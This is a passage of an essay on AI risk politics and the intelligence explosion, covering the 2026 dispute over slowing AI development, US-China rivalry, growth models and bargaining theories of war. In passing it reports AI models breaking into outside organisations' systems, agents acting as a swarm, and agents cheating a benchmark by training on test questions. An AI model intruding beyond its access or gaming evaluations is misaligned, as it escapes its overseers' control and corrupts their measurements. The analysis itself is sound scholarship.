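Geraci's religious parallel fits Kurzweil far better than Wiener or Good, neither of whom promised people new bodies. It fits Yudkowsky's later work only in part, because that work predicts doom and offers very little hope of paradise. The parallel may also explain why some people wanted to believe the forecasts. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045 and has said he hopes to live long enough to avoid death altogether. But a belief can satisfy a religious longing and still be true, so the parallel is a reason to check the forecasts more carefully but cannot replace checking them.

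In 2026 people who feared AI were still accusing each other of treating its risks like a religion. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged readers to avoid "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that the label was a way to lower the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei. Eight months later Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

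### Open letters and a new Manhattan Project

Politicians began to take notice after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. Musk signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Nuclear war appeared only as a comparison for the size of the danger. The statement didn't describe how extinction would happen, so people with quite different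 fears could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that the people building AI took the risk seriously, but they do little to establish how large it was.

In 2024, a different framing reached Washington, in which the main danger was a superhuman machine in Chinese hands and the remedy was for the United States to build one first. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach AGI first. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI its top recommendation. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI companies and priority for their supplies.

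The commission did not show that the Chinese government had a comparable project. The comparison with the 1940s is awkward here, because the Americans who started the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb that Germany never came close to building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, soon raised another objection, that rivals might sabotage such a project before it succeeded.

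The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, instead called for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Its signers included Hinton; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement listed national security among its concerns but did not say what countries that joined a ban should do about a state that ignored it.

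### The dispute of September 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) attributes Claude's intrusions to a configuration error that gave models being tested access to the internet.

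On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He suggested a temporary ban on improving the models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

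Coxon had no financial stake in the alarm. He told Axios, in an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what people would do as the pressure grew, and thought fear of OpenAI and of China was already an excuse for moving fast. His posts are therefore strong evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but they contain little new evidence that the belief is correct.

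Amodei answered on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which he thought the AI agents had acted as a swarm and sacrificed individual members for the group's success. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

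Amodei's plan had three steps, which he thought need not come strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not propose a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, and he compared such an effort to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

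Rivals were unusually quick to back Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Hassabis supported Amodei too, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most AI chips, thought the risks were overblown.

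President Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that he accepted there could be some guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if killer robots were coming, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots".

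David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, argued more convincingly that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of fearing lawsuits and, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported, of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. This is a fair challenge to a company acting alone, but it doesn't address Amodei's point that a company that slows down by itself loses its place to one that doesn't, and that some agreements between competitors need government support to be legal.

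On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a White House accord. It commits companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. None of the four layers of control limits the speed of progress. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump's remarks at the event, where he said "You're going to have a winner and a loser" and doubted there would be a second place.

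The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to whatever federal law already called AI. Bostrom had preferred "superintelligence" because it was the more precise word, but in American government documents it now includes quite ordinary software.

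In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing development was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and so inducing others to race. Amodei accepts that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but he believes it also pulls competitors towards safer practices. Vinge, who was outside the industry and had no product to sell, had made the same claim about competition in 1993.

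### Beijing's warnings and its refusal to slow

Chinese officials have described losing control of AI in terms close to Vinge's. In a 2025 safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might undergo sudden leaps in intelligence, obtain resources and copy itself without human help, and end up "competing with humanity for control". The 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that AI must always remain under human control.

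Beijing nevertheless rejected Amodei's proposal. A foreign ministry spokesman called American talk of slowing down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In the same essay as his proposal, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world, and he had asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This made the proposal easy to dismiss, because a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a request for China to slow down and stay behind.

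Chinese engineers told the Journal that the danger seemed distant because they believed they trailed the American laboratories by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thought people at American laboratories might be seeing more dangerous things because their models were further ahead. If so, Chinese views could change as Chinese models catch up, but there would then be less time to reach any agreement.

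Analysts interviewed in CBS News's *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* suggested smaller steps. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubted that a coordinated slowdown was the right way to approach China, but thought the two countries could share cybersecurity practices and work together against terrorist use of AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that each country reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Xi visited Washington later in September, and the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis without requiring either side to slow down.

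### Is the race a pretext?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on global risks, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little sign of China's leaders racing towards superintelligence and that talk of a race could start one. In April 2026 he and his colleagues Lu, Snell and Hashim accused AI companies of promoting the idea of a race with China in order to avoid regulation.

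OpenAI's own statements give the charge some support. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield it from state laws and to protect its right to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that without that right America would lose the race to China. Two months later Altman told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous. The company used the race as an argument against rules it disliked, though its leaders may well have believed the argument too.

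By September 2026 the roles had partly reversed. The heads of the leading companies were asking for rules, and politicians were citing China as the reason to refuse. Sacks accuses companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain regulation that suits them, which is almost the opposite of Ó hÉigeartaigh's accusation. Both accusations could be true of different companies, or of the same company in different years.

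The usual reply to the charge is that the rivalry is real, whoever profits from talking about it. The Journal's reporting supports this. A senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. The company Z.AI said in August that it had done so. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that they would work for two years on AI that can improve itself, and would also spend heavily on safety. The claim that nobody in China is pursuing the intelligence explosion can therefore no longer be defended. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is directing a race to superintelligence, as the American commission feared in 2024.

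Even a real rivalry does not show how large a lead is worth having. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but points out that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how a better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei hopes to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they can slow down without falling behind, but a larger lead gives Beijing more reason to fear it.

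## How fast machine intelligence could grow

Governments need time to respond when a rival is growing stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that states and societies may be able to adapt if superintelligence develops slowly. An intelligence explosion could instead give one state a decisive lead before the others understood what was happening.

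In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. AI advisers might help, but leaders would still think and talk at human speed.

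### The feedback loop

Whether the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much harder each further improvement is than the last. The simplest model is one equation:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is AI's ability on some scale, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is below 1, doubling AI's ability less than doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate falls. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and ability grows without limit as a fixed date approaches.

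Suppose that ability starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no limit |

After one year the three cases are almost the same, and measurements of AI are too rough to distinguish 1.6 from 1.8. Much of the time for negotiating might be gone before anyone could be sure which case was real.

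The model fails where the last column reaches infinity, because its equation leaves out whatever would slow growth down, so the infinity is not a forecast. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a well-known 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and predicted infinitely many people by 2026.

According to the equation, if r is 1, the leader is always about 1.3 times as capable as a rival who stays six months behind. If r is 1.5, the leader is 1.4 times as capable after one year and 4 times as capable after three and a half years.

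In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains where r comes from. In the models he reviews, I measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, so doubling I doubles the number of digital researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. In these models, r = 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive only if λ is larger than β.

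For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, which would make r negative and rule out an explosion. But they cite estimates that doubling research effort has more than doubled performance in several areas of software, which implies an r above 1. They see a roughly even chance that AI software could drive its own acceleration. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI software is an exception to the general rule that ideas get harder to find.

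### The case for an explosion

Chalmers defended Good's idea that each machine could design a better one. He argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, a claim he called the proportionality thesis. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine.

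Chalmers thought the gains might even get larger. He cited Alan Turing, whose design ability was not very different from an average person's but who helped to create the computer. The argument is little help in estimating speed, though. Chalmers expected superintelligence within decades of AI surpassing the most intelligent human, which he considered a cautious estimate.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI could find better algorithms to run on existing chips, improve chip technology to make new chips more powerful, and automate chip production to make more of them. The software loop is the quickest because it needs no new hardware, and it would tend to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that needed all three loops would start more slowly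 and involve many countries and industries, so rivals would probably see it coming and might have a share in it.

Davidson's own estimate for software is fairly moderate. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he thought in March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and might make as many as ten. Even at the lower rate, a rival country six months behind would be missing as much progress as used to take a year and a half.

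MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology in general could advance explosively even if r is below 1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. In early 2025, the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because models were becoming about ten times more efficient and companies were expanding the hardware to run them about 2.5-fold. This growth makes little difference while AI does little research, but once AI matches the effort of all human researchers, it would soon contribute far more than they do.

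They calculate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, with no software feedback loop and no larger training runs, research effort rises ten-million-fold. That leaves a large margin for delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment, and they think a decade of such rapid progress is more likely than not. They assume that twice as many digital researchers do twice as much research work, apart from some duplication. This is doubtful if the researchers are copies that share the same blind spots.

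### The case against

Thorstad accepts that AI may reach human level but doubts that its growth would stay fast for long. His first reason is that new ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Digital researchers would face the same problem, since they too would make the easiest discoveries first.

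A single slow step can also hold up the whole process. If engineers can't speed up the steps that take a tenth of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Physical limits add to the difficulty, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

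Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is persuasive. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his success is poor evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer. Bostrom's version of the argument has a similar weakness. It uses the steady improvement of chips to suggest that progress gets easier as machines improve, but chips improved steadily only because companies spent far more on research.

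Another of Thorstad's objections is weaker. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Thorstad mainly disputes that growth would continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. His arguments do not rule out a few years of rapid progress, which could be enough to alarm a rival.

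Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly make AI superhuman at everything else. He thinks AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet holds huge numbers of programs. For most other work it holds only descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

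An AI company could try to simulate the missing practice, but it would have to judge success by its own tests. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automated graders accept on one popular test. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Superintelligence would therefore have to develop through years of real-world use.

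If Reed is right, rivals would have more warning, because they could watch AI spread through an economy or an army. But his argument doesn't apply to tasks that consist of text and are easy to check. Breaking into computers is largely such a task, so AI could develop dangerous abilities in cyberwarfare well before it is good at running a government.

### How long each generation takes

The simple equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a company may need months to train a new model, and the old model does the research until training finishes. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and he uses it to test both sides' claims.

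How often new systems arrive makes a large difference to the worked example, in which ability became infinite after four years with r at 1.5. If a new system arrives only once a year, and each gain follows the same rule, ability after four years is about 8.8. If one arrives every three months, it is about 40.

Ord proves that in a loop with separate steps, ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generations shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. This happens if each generation takes half as long as the one before, but not if they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that sum has no limit. When the total length is finite, even small gains make ability infinite by a fixed date, as long as they add up without limit. If the generation time stays above some minimum, ability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however fast the gains grow.

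Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades, and improving a model's basic training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model stays the same. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers, settles at a faster exponential rate and finally levels off.

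This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but it does little to show that AI would be safe. If AI made research only ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress each year without any change in the shape of the growth curve.

Ord also warns against reading too much into short-run data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be startling, but it would not show that ability was heading for infinity. A slow period would not rule out an explosion later. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which might also be more useful to governments than more test scores.

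### What AI can do in AI research

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much they use AI. Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at the leading laboratories now programmed entirely through AI systems. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents' effort was still less than the human staff's.

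These figures measure the amount of work done, which may include failed experiments and discarded code. Programming is also only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only twice as fast. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that reports of AI's contributions favour successes. Faster progress in the models would be better evidence, but analysts can see it only afterwards, and they must still separate AI's contribution from the effects of human work and extra computing power. The same difficulty applies to Amodei's statement in September that AI was drastically speeding up its own development.

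Direct tests give AI a research task and measure the result. In one from early 2026, agents had to train basic language models further to improve their scores on a set of tests. Clark reported in *LLMs training other LLMs* that the best agent's models scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before the extra training and 51.1% for versions trained by human teams. The best score had been 9.9% the previous September, so the gap with human teams was closing quickly. Some agents cheated by training the models on the test questions.

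Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents ample resources and the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The sample was only two questions, and researchers may be hard to please about their own subject. Still, the study tests whether AI can carry an open question through to a sound answer, which figures on code do not measure.

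These tests and the companies' figures suggest that AI has taken over much of the labour of AI research faster than it has learned to tell good ideas from bad ones. If so, human judgement limits the speed of the loop. Nobody knows how long that will last, and a laboratory could still make considerable progress by having AI try thousands of ordinary ideas.

AI researchers have long been divided over whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents assessed the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same range as in 2016.

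### Limits outside the computer

Better AI doesn't immediately produce better medicines, factories or weapons. Drug trials take time because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data, design far better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. This is plausible in fields such as chemistry, where the underlying laws are well known. Reed's objection is stronger where success depends on how people behave.

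Factories are slow to build too. A new power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly calculate that automated factories able to copy themselves in two years would double in number about every two and a half years if they spent three-quarters of their capacity on copying. They think robots could eventually shorten this to months. People would have to help build the first robots, so this "industrial explosion" would start gradually.

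Armies face a further delay from procurement. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant idea must go through purchasing and production before anyone can use it. An AI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but the army would still have to test it, buy it and train soldiers to use it. Software avoids most of these delays. A sudden rise in AI ability could therefore change a state's cyber capabilities within days, but would take years to change what it can do with ships and missiles.

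In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether rapid improvements in computing could make economic growth accelerate without end, and looked for signs of this across the whole economy. The answer depends on how easily information can replace ordinary goods and human labour. If it replaces them poorly, the fast-improving sector shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did when it became very productive, and the slower sectors hold back growth. If it replaces them well, the fast-improving sector comes to dominate the economy.

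Nordhaus proposed several tests, including whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. Most of the results were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data came from before the current AI boom, so they are of little use for judging 2026, but economists can repeat the tests. Any warning would come late, however, because a software explosion inside one company could advance far before it showed up in national statistics.

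## Why rivals fight when both would lose by it

A state whose machines improve quickly gives its rivals reason to fear it, but fear alone does not explain a war, because war destroys lives and wealth on both sides. If two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from doing so.

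Scholars used to explain a war usually by what the attacker wanted. Textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining, according to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025). American officers learn the same theory, which *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson, 2026) explains through the sale of a used car. Writers on AI also use it. For example, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) applies it to conflict between humans and machines.

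### The bargaining range

Suppose that sides A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting. A's average gain from war is therefore p − a, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B's is 1 − p − b, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. The shares for A between p − a and p + b form the bargaining range, the peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, the bargaining range is between 0.4 and 0.6.

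A change in strength moves this range but does not eliminate it. If p were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so A would get more but would have no more reason to fight. Unequal power is therefore not enough to explain a war.

The costs a and b are measured relative to the value of the stake, so the same number of deaths counts as a lower a when a government cares more about winning. Leaders who expected superintelligence to decide their country's whole future might give even terrible losses little weight, which would leave a narrow range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

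Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would rather have half the stake than an even chance of all or nothing. He thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception.

### Secrets and bluffs

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B still puts A's chance at 0.5. A wants at least 0.7 and B will give at most 0.6, so they fight. At least one of them is wrong, and a deal that would leave both better off than war still exists, but they can't find it.

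The two sides could in principle compare their evidence and correct the mistake. But if A announces that it has a powerful secret weapon, B has little reason to believe it, because A could be bluffing to get better terms. Proving the claim may also ruin the advantage, since B could then prepare a defence. For example, if a government proved that it had found a flaw in a rival's military software, the rival could repair the flaw.

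Fearon illustrates the problem with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians made no serious concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan couldn't talk them out of this belief, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

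The two sides can also agree on p and still fight, if A does not know how much B minds the losses war would bring. A must then choose between a modest demand that B will surely accept and a larger one that B might fight over, and A may rationally risk the larger one. Asking B doesn't help much, because B may bluff. On 18 July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a bluffer might not dare to do it, but it makes war more likely.

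Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024), a survey of the mathematical work, concludes that better negotiation would solve only part of this problem. If the sides know each other's strength and are unsure only about the costs of war, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will accept. If strength is secret and uncertain enough, no procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will hold out for a large share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong unless large demands carry some risk of war.

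Their theorem also gives a minimum for that risk. Suppose A's secret strength can raise its chance of winning by up to 0.4 and B's can lower it by up to 0.4, so the true chance is between 0.1 and 0.9. If every level of secret strength is equally likely and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the chance of war is at least a quarter under any procedure.

### Promises that cannot bind

Rivals with no secrets from each other may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose the declining side would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 from the next period on. If there is a war, it loses 0.1 in every period and the division is settled for good, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole stake for the current period, worth 1. After that, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rising side can leave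 it with nothing.

The table shows the declining side's total payoff over different time horizons, and includes a milder case in which its chance of winning falls only to 0.4.

| Periods | Fight now | Wait, if the chance falls to 0.1 | Wait, if the chance falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 |

After the steep fall, war pays for a side that looks three periods ahead. After the mild one, it pays only beyond seven.

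The rising side could prevent the war if it could credibly promise to share the stake equally in every period. Each side would then get 0.5 a period, compared with 0.4 from fighting now (if the rising side would also lose 0.1 by fighting). But once the rising side has a 0.9 chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 a period from a war, so it will no longer settle for 0.5, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both sides would welcome a guarantee but know it would be worthless. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it.

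In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. It need not think its rival is aggressive or expect an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived the general condition that if both sides care enough about the future, war follows when power shifts by more in one period than peace saves. In the example, peace saves the two sides a total of 0.2 a period. A fall of 0.4 in the declining side's chance of winning is larger than that, so no way of sharing the savings would prevent war. A fall of 0.1 is smaller, so whether they fight depends on who gets the savings. In the table, the rising side takes them all. If the declining side could keep them, it would get 0.5 a period after the smaller fall and would never gain by fighting.

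This is why the speed of AI progress matters so much for war. If a rival gains the same total strength over many periods, the balance shifts only slightly in each, and the benefits of avoiding war may be enough to make up for that shift.

A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this custom as an example. A state could in principle share or limit its AI for the same reason, but its rivals would have to be able to check that it had done so.

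The thing rivals are fighting over may make whoever gets it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell explains that the sides can avoid war through a long series of small concessions if each one changes the balance only a little. The danger comes from a concession that makes one side much stronger all at once, such as giving up a mountain pass.

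Powell adds a different reason for war, which is that a state may prefer one war to paying for defence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, even though he seems to have believed that deterrence would work.

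This argument assumes that victory lasts. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless the fighting destroys one side. If the beaten rival can rebuild, fighting now is worth less than 0.4 a period and waiting looks better.

### Striking first, and stakes that can't be divided

Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. States are in a similar position if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two states must divide something worth 1, whichever strikes first wins it all with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. Each state can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so each wants at least 0.6 to stay peaceful, and together they want more than there is to divide. Peace can hold only if the gap between a side's chances of winning when it strikes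 first and when it strikes second, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, is no larger than the combined costs of war, here 0.2.

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another rapid shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. The difference from preventive war is the time available, which may be hours instead of years.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 overestimated that advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, which makes secrets and bluffs more dangerous.

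Mistrust can make the problem worse. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, a few leaders would attack no matter what the other side did. Nobody can tell who they are, so leaders who prefer peace but have little to lose from war also attack, out of fear of them. This gives somewhat more cautious leaders a reason to attack, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking.

Some stakes seem impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and a throne cannot be split. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts. He argues that the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the stake itself.

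Powell argues that if A would win a war with probability 0.5, a coin toss gives each side the same chance without the cost of fighting, so each expects 0.5 instead of 0.4. The real difficulty is that the loser could still go to war, which makes this a commitment problem too. The argument is sound for a side that cares only about results. It works less well for holy places, where Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or belief may also rule out a coin toss.

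### How well the model fits real wars

The basic model treats each state as a single person who weighs the losses from war correctly. Real leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Fearon thought such motives very important in practice and left them out only to see whether war could happen without them. Powell later split one of the states into two factions. The ruling faction may prefer a war to a settlement that would be better for the country if victory makes it more likely to stay in power.

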